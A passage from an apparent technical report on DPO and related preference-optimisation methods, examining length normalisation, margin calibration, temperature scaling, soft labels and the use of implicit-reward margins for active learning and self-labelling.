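The last term now depends on the length of the answer, so it cancels between two answers only if they are equally long. A model trained with length-normalised DPO can still predict the labels well, but its margin is no longer the exact difference in reward that DPO's derivation gives for the optimal policy.

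A length penalty can keep that link if it enters before training. Park and colleagues subtract α times the number of tokens from the reward in the original RLHF goal and repeat the derivation. The result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The length term has the opposite sign to the one in Chen and colleagues' formula, which is easy to get wrong. During training, the added term accounts for the annotators' preference for longer answers, so the log-ratio does not have to account for it. Confidence can then be calculated without the length term, to compare the answers with length corrected for, or with it, to predict which answer the annotators would choose. If developers had trained the example policy with an α of 0.01, the value that Park and colleagues used for one set of dialogue models, these two confidences would be 0.62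 and 0.69.

### SimPO's target margin

SimPO's training formula contains one more constant, the target margin γ:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w)-r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. With a γ of 1, the chosen answer's reward has to be 1 higher before the formula gives it a probability of even 0.5, so training keeps pushing the two apart. The settings in *SimPO* range from 0.3 to 1.6, with one later model at 3.

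One should leave γ out when computing a confidence, because the formula subtracts it from the chosen answer's margin, and on a new pair nobody has chosen yet. In the worked example, SimPO's margin is 0.2. Subtracting a γ of 1 gives answer 1 a probability of σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and treating answer 2 as the chosen one gives it σ(−1.2) = 0.23. The two add up to 0.54 instead of 1. For a related formula, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* explains that each probability is the chance that an answer wins by more than a threshold, so the sum leaves out the cases where neither does.

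Leaving γ out of the confidence calculation makes the probabilities add up to 1 but does not undo its effect on training. For pairs on which annotators agree 73% of the time, a γ of 1 moves the margin that minimises the loss from 1 to about 1.64, which raises the confidence from 0.73 to 0.84. A SimPO model that fits its training data perfectly is therefore overconfident, and its scale needs refitting.

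Raising γ increased the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs, but it did not steadily improve the models' writing. *SimPO* measured writing quality on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, first rose with γ and then fell, so the most accurate margins can come from a policy whose writing has already got worse. Tuning γ instead of setting it to zero raised the win rate from 16.8% to 21.5% for one Mistral 7B model and from 30.9% to 32.1% for another. A larger γ also spread the reward margins more widely and lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers, and *SimPO* warns that this can eventually make the model's writing degenerate.

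### Mixed results from averaging

Averaging matters for SimPO. Without the division by length, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for the first Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the second, and the models produced long, repetitive text. They also learned poorly from pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter, and those pairs ended up with negative margins.

The same change gave inconsistent results for DPO. An appendix to *SimPO* reports that length normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for the first model but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% for the second. The model that improved had been trained on preference data with a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected answers in the other model's data were of similar length.

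Later comparisons are just as mixed. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested length-normalised DPO with an added regularisation term on the original AlpacaEval. This method scored 0.4 points below ordinary DPO for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.6 points above it for OLMo 7B. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own variant of DPO gave significantly worse results on two chat benchmarks. The paper argues that normalisation in effect lowers β and optimises the average reward per token to the detriment of the total.

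*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports the most favourable recent result, and it combines averaging with two other changes. It subtracts a target margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference, then divides the result by a scale between 0.5 and 2 that is learned for each prompt. The scale is meant to make training less sensitive on prompts where preferences are uncertain, but with a summed log-ratio it can respond to length instead. In an example constructed in the paper, two prompts have the same target margin, average answer length and log-ratio difference per token, but the answers to one vary more in length. Fitting on sums gives that prompt a larger scale, while fitting on averages gives both prompts a scale of 1.

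The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B separate the contributions. Each percentage is a win rate against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, with a reward model as judge:

| | Same scale for every prompt | Learned scale for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| Average per token | 56.6% | 65.3% |

Each change alone adds less than two points, which is within the margin of error, but together they add more than ten. The winning answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, so the judge was not simply favouring longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the combined method had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

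All of these scores measure the answers a model writes, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of its margins, as the experiment with γ shows. Computing a confidence from the combined method also requires both the policy and the network that predicts the scale. One can discard this network when generating text, but the confidence depends on the scale because it is part of the sigmoid's input in training.

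### What a length correction can spoil

A longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. Suppose answer 1 in the worked example consists of answer 2 followed by 30 tokens of useful explanation. The first 10 tokens contribute 3 to the log-ratio and the other 30 contribute 5, or about 0.17 each. Training has made every part of the explanation more likely, yet adding it lowers the average from 0.3 to 0.2, so length-normalised DPO gives the answer a higher score without it. Neither formula can separate explanation from padding by length alone, so if the 30 tokens were padding with the same log-ratios, the scores would be identical and the sum would wrongly rank the longer answer higher.

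*BA-DPO* (2026) found this kind of overcorrection on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. It compared how well the implicit reward predicted the annotators' labels on pairs of answers that differed in length and on pairs that did not. The training penalty of Park and colleagues removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO had caused, but the implicit reward became biased towards the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. *BA-DPO* instead learns the size of its correction during training. The learned value settled between 0.69 and 0.81, well below the 0.99 obtained by counting every win of a longer answer as bias.

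Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they doubled their penalty. In the runs trained only on the model's own answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 13.3% without a penalty to 18.9% with an α of 0.023, then fell to 14.4% with an α of 0.046. The average answer shrank from 2,570 characters to 2,109 and then to 876. Choosing α so that winners and losers have the same average length assumes that quality and length are unrelated. That may be reasonable for general chat, but not for tasks such as proofs, where a short answer often leaves out a step.

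Averaging can also dilute the effect of the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. The rejected answer shares most of its wording with the chosen one but names 1 instead of 99. Suppose a wrong token like this makes a difference of 4 between two answers' log-ratios, and the contributions of the other tokens cancel. Ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.60 whatever the length. For the same error, length-normalised DPO with a β of 5 gives 0.73 if the answers have 20 tokens and 0.52 if they have 200.

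Neutral tokens also distort the sum, because their log-ratios rarely cancel exactly. If each varies independently with a standard deviation of about 0.3, the total over 200 tokens has a standard deviation of about 4, which is as much as the decisive token contributes. Both formulas weight all tokens equally, and several studies suggest that this is a mistake. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) describes a "fluency trap", in which average log-probability can systematically favour incorrect answers when predictable filler outnumbers the tokens that carry the reasoning. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averaged over only the least probable tokens of each reasoning trace. Correct and incorrect traces differed most when it used the lowest 10%, and the difference shrank steadily beyond 15%. Both papers study probabilities under a single model, so their findings apply more directly to SimPO than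 to log-ratios.

However, picking the important tokens is not easy. Some improbable tokens are openers such as "Okay" or "Alright", which another word could replace without harm. The tokens with the largest implicit rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026), which learns a weight for each token, found that only about a third of the tokens in the top 20% by weight early in training were still in the top 20% at the end.

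Finally, suppressing length can replace a model's length bias with another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 but lowered its accuracy from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Runs without the penalty showed none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt add tokens. The experiment did not use implicit rewards, but a length penalty in DPO also favours answers without caveats.

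Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction that adjusts a reward model's scores after training. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than before. Because margin confidence compares answers to a single prompt, a pooled correlation near zero is weak evidence that the correction has removed the effect of length. A more direct check is to measure accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

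## Whether the sigmoid's output is a calibrated probability

Margin confidence estimates how likely a labeller like those behind the training data is to prefer answer 1, so its meaning depends on who or what supplied the labels. The labellers may be people, but in UltraFeedback the labeller is an AI model that scores the answers. In the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data, the label records which of two models wrote the answer, so the sigmoid estimates the probability that the larger model wrote answer 1. Combining votes also changes what the sigmoid estimates. If 70% of annotators prefer answer 1, a majority of three random annotators prefers it 78% of the time, so a policy trained on majority labels should give a higher confidence than one trained on individual votes.

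### The margin with the lowest loss

Suppose a share $q$ of labellers prefers answer 1, and the training data contain many of their labels for the same pair. The average DPO loss at a margin $m$ is

$$L(m)=-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m)-q$, so the loss is lowest where the sigmoid equals $q$:

$$m=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The best margin is 0 for an even split, 0.85 for $q=0.7$, 2.2 for $q=0.9$ and 4.6 for $q=0.99$. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same result in terms of the policy. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the two answers by $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $q=0.7$, the factor is about 4,800. When labellers are evenly split, the factor is 1, so the policy should leave the odds unchanged.

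In principle, then, DPO's loss favours calibrated confidences. The difficulty is that few datasets contain many labels for the same pair.

### Saturation with one label per pair

With a single hard label, $q$ is 1 for that pair and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can reach the implied target probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward.

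Margins stay finite partly because a network responds similarly to similar pairs. For example, ten nearly identical pairs might be labelled seven one way and three the other. If the policy cannot distinguish them, the loss is lowest when all ten have a margin of 0.85, which gives a confidence of 0.70, matching the split in the labels. If the policy can memorise each pair, it can lower the loss further by moving seven margins towards plus infinity and three towards minus infinity. Every confidence then approaches 0 or 1, and none reflects the 70% split. How far the margins move depends on model size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

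A larger β does not prevent DPO from degenerating. The policy needs smaller log-ratios to reach a given margin, but the loss still falls as the margin grows. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier papers that found this degeneration on finite datasets with deterministic labels, whatever the value of β.

Kim, Seo and colleagues tracked the margins of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs over three passes through the training data. The margins rose gradually in the first two passes and sharply in the third. The model's score on MT-bench, a test of written answers, fell during the third pass. The confidence for the same pair of answers can therefore depend heavily on when the developers stopped training.

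### Tied translations

Developers often remove the close pairs that could teach a policy to give confidences near 0.5. For Llama 3, Meta kept pairs whose chosen answer was labelled better or significantly better and discarded pairs of similar answers. For Qwen2, a reward model selected the best and worst of several answers to form each pair.

Chen, Yang and colleagues examined how a policy trained on such data treats a close pair. They used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, to write 32 English translations of each Chinese source sentence. BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored each one against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, whose "winner" was the one with the slightly higher score. The researchers trained some policies on clear pairs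 only and others on equal numbers of clear and tied pairs, then measured reward margins on new pairs built in the same way. The table gives the mean margin of the labelled winner and the standard deviation:

| Training | Clear pairs, β = 0.1 | Tied pairs, β = 0.1 | Clear pairs, β = 1 | Tied pairs, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 10.0 ± 11.1 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
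| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 2.5 ± 3.3 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |
| Rao-Kupper variant, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 3.0 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| Davidson variant, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 4.9 ± 6.3 | 0.0 ± 2.4 |

The policy trained only on clear pairs (first row) gave the great majority of tied pairs a probability near 0 or near 1. Its mean margin on tied pairs is still close to zero, as in every other row, because the two extremes cancel out. The standard deviation of its margins is 13.2, and a margin of that size corresponds to a confidence of 0.999998. Adding ties to the training data moved the probabilities towards 0.5, though many were still far from it. With a standard deviation of 4.8, confidences of 0.99 are not unusual.

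Probabilities near 0 or 1 on tied pairs would be justified only if the policy usually picked the translation with the higher BLEURT score. BLEURT is a deterministic labeller that always prefers the higher score, however small the difference, so such extreme probabilities might then be correct. But if the margins in the first row are roughly normally distributed, a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2 imply that the policy picked the higher-scoring translation only about 52% of the time. Its confidence was often close to 1 even though its picks were barely better than chance. Even on clear pairs, a margin one standard deviation below the mean is −3.8, which is a confidence of 0.98 in the worse translation.

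There is a reason developers leave ties out, however. Adding them to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. The two variants in the table avoid this by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with one that allows a third outcome, a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, an answer wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

$$P(1\text{ wins})=\sigma(m-\alpha),\qquad P(2\text{ wins})=\sigma(-m-\alpha),$$

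and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to ln 3, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Both variants produced translations about as good as those from DPO on clear pairs, with much smaller margins on ties.

With either variant, the plain sigmoid no longer equals the probability of a win. At a margin of 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, but the Rao-Kupper model gives answer 1 a 0.71 chance of winning, a 0.25 chance of tying and a 0.04 chance of losing. The Davidson model, also set so that equal answers tie half the time, gives 0.53, 0.39 and 0.07 for the same outcomes. If there is no tie, the probability that answer 1 wins is still 0.88 in the Davidson model, but 0.94 in the Rao-Kupper model.

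### How weakly margins track preference strength

If margins were calibrated, they would be larger where labellers agree more. Few datasets record how many labellers would agree on a pair, so researchers often use the strength of a preference instead. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* supports this substitution with an analysis of HelpSteer3, in which several people rated each pair on a scale that includes strength. The analysis tested whether some annotators' ratings predicted another's choice. When the other annotators all slightly preferred the same answer, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When their preference was moderate or strong, the held-out annotator agreed every time, across nearly 4,000 votes. These rates overstate agreement in general, because requiring the others to be unanimous excludes the most contested pairs, but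 stronger preferences were clearly more reproducible.

DPO margins are a poor measure of how strongly one answer is preferred to another. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and compared its margins on test pairs with the difference between AI judges' scores for the two answers. For ordinary DPO, the correlation was 0.29, so the score gap accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the margins. The policy still gave the labelled winner the higher implicit reward in 71% of pairs. With only 5,000 training pairs, the correlation fell to 0.12 and the accuracy to 63%.

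Noise in the judges' scores probably lowers these correlations. Saturation could also lower an ordinary correlation by stretching some margins far more than others. But the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the margins, was just as low, at 0.30 with the full data, so the margins were in the wrong order as well as on the wrong scale.

Training on preference strength helped a little. When the researchers subtracted the judges' score gap from the margin in the loss, so that stronger preferences required larger margins, the rank correlation rose to 0.35. Their own method does not need scores. An annotator sees two preference pairs and indicates which preference is stronger, and the policy learns to give that preference the larger margin. In simulated experiments, where the score gaps determined these judgements, the rank correlation reached 0.37.

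The method's two versions differed in how they selected comparisons. One compared randomly chosen preferences, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. Its accuracy was 71%, the same as for ordinary DPO. The other represented every preference equally and reached 80%, getting more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. However, its rank correlation was no better, and its ordinary correlation fell to 0.24, so the large gain in accuracy did not make the size of a margin more informative.

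### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the policy alone. Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same positive number $T$ before applying the sigmoid:

$$p_T=\sigma(m/T).$$

One chooses $T$ by minimising the average loss on labelled pairs that were not used in training,

$$\hat T=\arg\min_{T>0}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-m_i/T}\right),$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of the labelled winner over the labelled loser in pair $i$. This is equivalent to replacing β with β/$T$ in the confidence calculation. A $T$ above 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

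Suppose a policy gives every pair a margin of 4 or −4 and picks the labelled winner 75% of the time. Its confidence in each pick is 0.98. Dividing the margins by the best $T$, 4/ln 3 or about 3.64, lowers the confidence to 0.75. The held-out pairs need only one label each, because the fit uses the overall rate of agreement. With 400 pairs, the estimate of that rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

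Temperature scaling, like changing β after training, does not alter which response is preferred in each pair or how the pairs rank by confidence. It therefore leaves accuracy and AUROC unchanged and cannot improve the rank correlation of 0.30 in the experiment by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues.

A fitted temperature also cannot separate ties from clear preferences when both have large margins. Suppose half the pairs in the example are clear, with 95% of picks correct, and half are ties, with 50% correct. The fitted temperature gives every pick a confidence of 0.725, which is too low for the clear pairs and too high for the ties, even though the ECE over all pairs is zero. The translation policy trained only on clear pairs has this problem. With a β of 0.1, its root-mean-square margin was 14.5 on clear pairs and 13.2 on ties. Any temperature high enough to bring confidence on the ties near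 0.5 would lower confidence on the clear pairs almost as much.

The fitted temperature $T$ also depends on the pairs used to fit it. Length can affect the implicit reward much more for a policy's own answers than for those in a preference dataset, so a $T$ fitted on the dataset may be wrong for the policy's answers.

### Soft labels

Other fixes change the training so that the loss is lowest at a finite margin. Conservative DPO replaces the target of 1 with a slightly lower number, the same for every pair. A target of 0.9 puts the lowest loss at a margin of 2.2. This removes the incentive for the margin to grow without limit, but narrow and overwhelming preferences still get the same target.

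Margin-matching preference optimisation (MMPO), the method that Kim, Seo and colleagues proposed, sets a separate target for each pair:

$$p=\sigma(\gamma\,\Delta s),$$

where $\Delta s$ is the difference between the two answers' quality scores and γ is a constant, unrelated to SimPO's target margin. With a γ of 0.5, a gap of 2 points on a ten-point scale gives a target of 0.73, and a gap of 6 points gives 0.95. The loss is lowest when the reward margin equals γ times the score gap, so pairs of similar quality should end up with small margins. There are many such pairs. In the version of UltraFeedback that Kim, Seo and colleagues used, 65% of pairs had a score gap of 2 points or less. Nath and colleagues found that about 17% of the pairs they examined had equal scores, although ordinary DPO treats one answer in each pair as the certain winner.

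Kim, Seo and colleagues tested the calibration of implicit rewards directly. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Gemma models on UltraFeedback, one with DPO and one with MMPO, and evaluated them on older sets of preference pairs, including human judgements of dialogues and summaries. The DPO model was overconfident in some confidence bins and underconfident in others. The MMPO model had a much lower ECE. It was also more accurate on these pairs (67.7% against 58.3%), which probably explains part of the lower ECE, since high confidence is more justified when more of the picks are right.

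The targets are not measured probabilities. Kim, Seo and colleagues chose γ for its accuracy on validation pairs, and accuracy does not show whether labellers would agree 73% of the time when the target is 0.73. A policy trained on these targets may therefore still need temperature scaling.

### Fixing the scale of the reward

The word "calibrated" has a different meaning in Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*. There it means that the implicit reward of each answer has the same scale as a true reward, not that a confidence matches a frequency. The method addresses a side effect of DPO, which depends only on the difference between two rewards and can lower the probability of the chosen answer as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more. Writing $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

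$$-\log\sigma(a_w-a_l)+\left(a_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(a_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The squared terms pull the chosen answer's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected one's towards −1/(2β). Overshooting these targets raises the loss, which stops the margin from growing without limit.

The targets are the same for every pair, so with a β of 0.1 the log-ratios should end up about 10 apart, whether the preference was narrow or overwhelming. Applying the sigmoid directly to that difference, as the first term of the loss does, gives a confidence of 0.99995. Multiplying the difference by β first, as in ordinary DPO, gives a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. Neither number reflects how often labellers agree, so getting a calibrated probability still requires fitting a temperature on labelled pairs.

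The experiments used implicit rewards but mainly evaluated the text the policies generated. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. The implicit rewards of the chosen answers fell below zero with DPO and kept rising with Cal-DPO. This is good evidence that the squared terms prevent the side effect, but it is not a test of confidence.

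### A learned scale for each prompt

A single temperature treats all prompts alike, although labellers may disagree more about a poem than about an arithmetic problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* learns a scale for each prompt, and dividing the margin by that scale allows for such differences. Unlike a single temperature, this can change the order of margins from different prompts, and therefore the AUROC. It cannot change which of two answers to the same prompt has the higher implicit reward.

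To learn the scale, the method splits the prompts into five groups and trains five preliminary policies, each on four of the groups. Each policy scores the pairs from the group it was not trained on, which keeps memorised margins out of the fit. A small network then learns to predict a scale from features of the prompt.

The data constrain this scale only weakly. Without information about preference strength, doubling both a prompt's scale and all its reward differences leaves the probabilities unchanged. Preference strength can resolve the ambiguity only if the prompt has several suitably different comparisons. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of the 22,756 training prompts have just one distinct pair of answers, so the network has to generalise from other prompts. The paper warns that the network's output may reflect errors by the preliminary policies as well as disagreement between annotators.

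The scale's range is also too narrow to undo severe saturation. At its maximum of 2, it lowers a margin of 4 to 2, and the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. But a margin of 13 falls only to 6.5, which still gives a confidence of 0.998. The method's win rates do not establish that the scaled confidences it derives from implicit rewards are calibrated.

### Uncertainty about the reward itself

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that labellers are evenly split or that the model has seen too few similar pairs to predict their choice. Collecting more labels would help only in the second case. To distinguish the two cases, some reward models estimate both a reward and the uncertainty around it. Combining the highest plausible reward for one answer with the lowest for the other gives an upper bound on the probability that the first is preferred, and the reverse combination gives a lower bound.

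In the report's running example, the implicit rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, and the confidence in answer 1 is 0.62. If each reward has an uncertainty of 0.2 and its bounds are two uncertainties above and below it, the margin could be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.3. The confidence then ranges from 0.43 to 0.79. Because this range includes values below 0.5, most labellers could prefer answer 2.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating this uncertainty, only one of which uses implicit rewards. That method trains a policy with DPO while randomly switching off some units just before the output layer. It then computes each implicit reward 20 times with different units switched off, and takes the average as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The other three use explicit reward models. One trains 20 small output networks on top of the same language model, another trains eight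 lightweight adapters that modify the language model, and the third uses a Bayesian calculation for a single linear output layer.

On RewardBench, most versions of all four methods had an ECE below 0.10, which suggests that implicit rewards need not be as badly saturated as in the translation experiment. The training data may explain part of the difference, since UltraFeedback contains many close pairs and the translation policy was trained on only the best and worst of 32 candidates. *RewardUQ* also tried different learning rates, values of β and dropout rates for the DPO-based method, and selected among settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation pairs. A DPO model tuned for the quality of its writing, rather than for calibration, may therefore do much worse.

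Low ECE also concealed differences between models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, mostly gave predictions near 0.5, which keeps calibration errors small but distinguishes few pairs. Its high-confidence predictions were slightly overconfident. Among the larger models, ranking scores, which reward confident correct picks and penalise confident wrong ones, improved less and less with size. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence.

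## Using the confidence to choose and label training data

A reward margin can guide training even when its sigmoid is a poor probability estimate. Labels are expensive, so some methods use margins to decide which pairs a labeller should see. Others use the margin in place of a labeller, or to select a small subset of an existing dataset for training.

### Asking for labels where the margin is large

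In active learning, a model's own predictions determine which examples people label next. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a version for DPO that repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of prompts and have the current policy write two answers to each.
2. Compute the reward margin between the two answers and ignore its sign.
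3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest margins to a labeller.
4. Train the original model again with DPO on all the pairs labelled so far.

Muldrew and colleagues wanted pairs on which the policy was confidently wrong, rather than pairs with a confidence near 0.5, where the model is least sure, because DPO makes its largest adjustments when the policy is confidently wrong. DPO scales each adjustment by one minus the confidence in the labelled winner. If the margin is 3, this factor is 0.95 when the labeller disagrees with the policy and 0.05 when the labeller agrees.

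That reasoning depends on the policy being badly calibrated. If its confidences were calibrated, the labeller would agree with 95% of its picks at a margin of 3, and the average factor for those pairs would be only 0.09. A pair with a margin of 0 has a factor of 0.5 whichever answer wins. Even if the labeller agreed with only half of the confident picks, their average factor would be no higher than 0.5.

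The experiments used two small models, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a Pythia with 805 million. GPT-2 had to complete IMDB film reviews so that they were positive, and Pythia had to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. The table gives win rates averaged over nine random seeds, against the original model's output for the reviews and human-written text for the summaries. The last column shows a variant that first selects prompts with high entropy, meaning that the policy's answers to them have low log-probabilities on average.

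| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Largest margins | High entropy, then largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

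The first 128 labels show no real difference because the policy is still identical to the reference model at that point, so every margin is zero and the ranking is arbitrary. The largest gain came at 256 labels on the reviews and is unlikely to be chance, since the standard errors are below 0.01. The gain shrank to 0.02 by 768 labels.

Muldrew and colleagues then compared the policy's confidence with GPT-4's labels on the selected pairs. As they had hoped, choosing pairs with large margins selected many on which the policy was confidently wrong. They describe the randomly chosen pairs as spread quite uniformly from confidently wrong to confidently right. A calibrated policy would not produce such a spread, because about nine in ten of the picks it made with a confidence of 0.9 would be right.

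It is less clear why these pairs helped. Each round of training restarts from the original model, where every pair has a margin of 0 and a factor of 0.5, so the selected pairs do not begin with larger adjustments. They may help by contradicting something the model wrongly generalised from the earlier labels. Pairs with large margins may also contain answers that differ clearly, which would make GPT-4's choice between them more reliable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

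### Random selection with newer models

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the variant with entropy on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They used several reward models and members of the GPT-5 family as the judge, one at a time, and averaged each result over three seeds.

Random selection had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. When GPT-5 both labelled the data and judged the results for Qwen2.5 7B on general instructions, random selection won 54.7% of comparisons with the starting model and active selection won 49.0%. On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 1.7B reached 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with actively selected pairs.

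Active selection did better than random selection in some unstable settings. When a weak reward model judged harmlessness, Gemma 2B lost an average of 12.4 points on standard benchmarks with random pairs and 0.4 points with actively selected ones. The random runs varied enormously, which suggests that a few collapsed. But active selection did not reliably prevent losses. With the same judge on general instructions, Llama 3.2 3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random selection.

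Win rates can also be a poor guide to whether training worked. In one Gemma 2B run, the policy's answers averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The win rate, as judged by a reward model trained for safety, was still above 70%.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models need little steering and that random pairs of their own answers already provide enough variety. They did not test this explanation directly, nor did they test selection by margin alone, which Muldrew and colleagues recommended as the simpler method. Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time could be worthwhile if each label needed an hour of an expert's time and the selected labels were more useful, but with the better judges they were no more useful than randomly selected ones.

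### Letting the policy label its own answers

In self-labelling, the model labels its own training pairs, so no separate labeller is needed. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. The resulting policy wrote two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts. They labelled the first answer as chosen if the policy's margin confidence in it was above 0.5, and the second otherwise. They trained the policy on these pairs, then repeated the process with 20,000 prompts and again with 30,000.

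| Method | Share of UltraFeedback labels used | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 3.3% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 100% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Three rounds labelled by prompting a language model | 3.3% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Three rounds labelled by PairRM, an explicit reward model | 3.3%, plus PairRM's own training data | 11.9% | 9.5% |
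| Spread Preference Annotation | 3.3% | 15.4% | 21.1% |

These are AlpacaEval 2 scores. The comparison with PairRM is the most informative, because both policies trained on fresh answers and PairRM was trained on about 500,000 pairs. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy's changing style. PairRM stays fixed as the answers become less like those it was trained on, whereas the implicit reward changes with the policy. The two methods scored about the same after one round and diverged in the second, which fits this explanation. On MT-bench, however, the self-labelled policy had no advantage, scoring 6.94 against 6.98 for PairRM's policy.

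The choice of reference model affected the labels too. In a comparison that changed only the labelling method in the second round, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.6% to 15.1% when the original fine-tuned model was the reference. It reached 13.7% with the previous round's policy as the reference, 13.6% with PairRM, and 12.8% with no reference model.

DICE, the labelling method of Chen and colleagues, scores 16 answers by implicit reward with a penalty for length, then pairs the best with the worst. It starts from a model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Two rounds of DICE raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. Two further rounds of DPO on the original pairs raised the Llama model only to 21.0% and lowered Zephyr to 5.0%.

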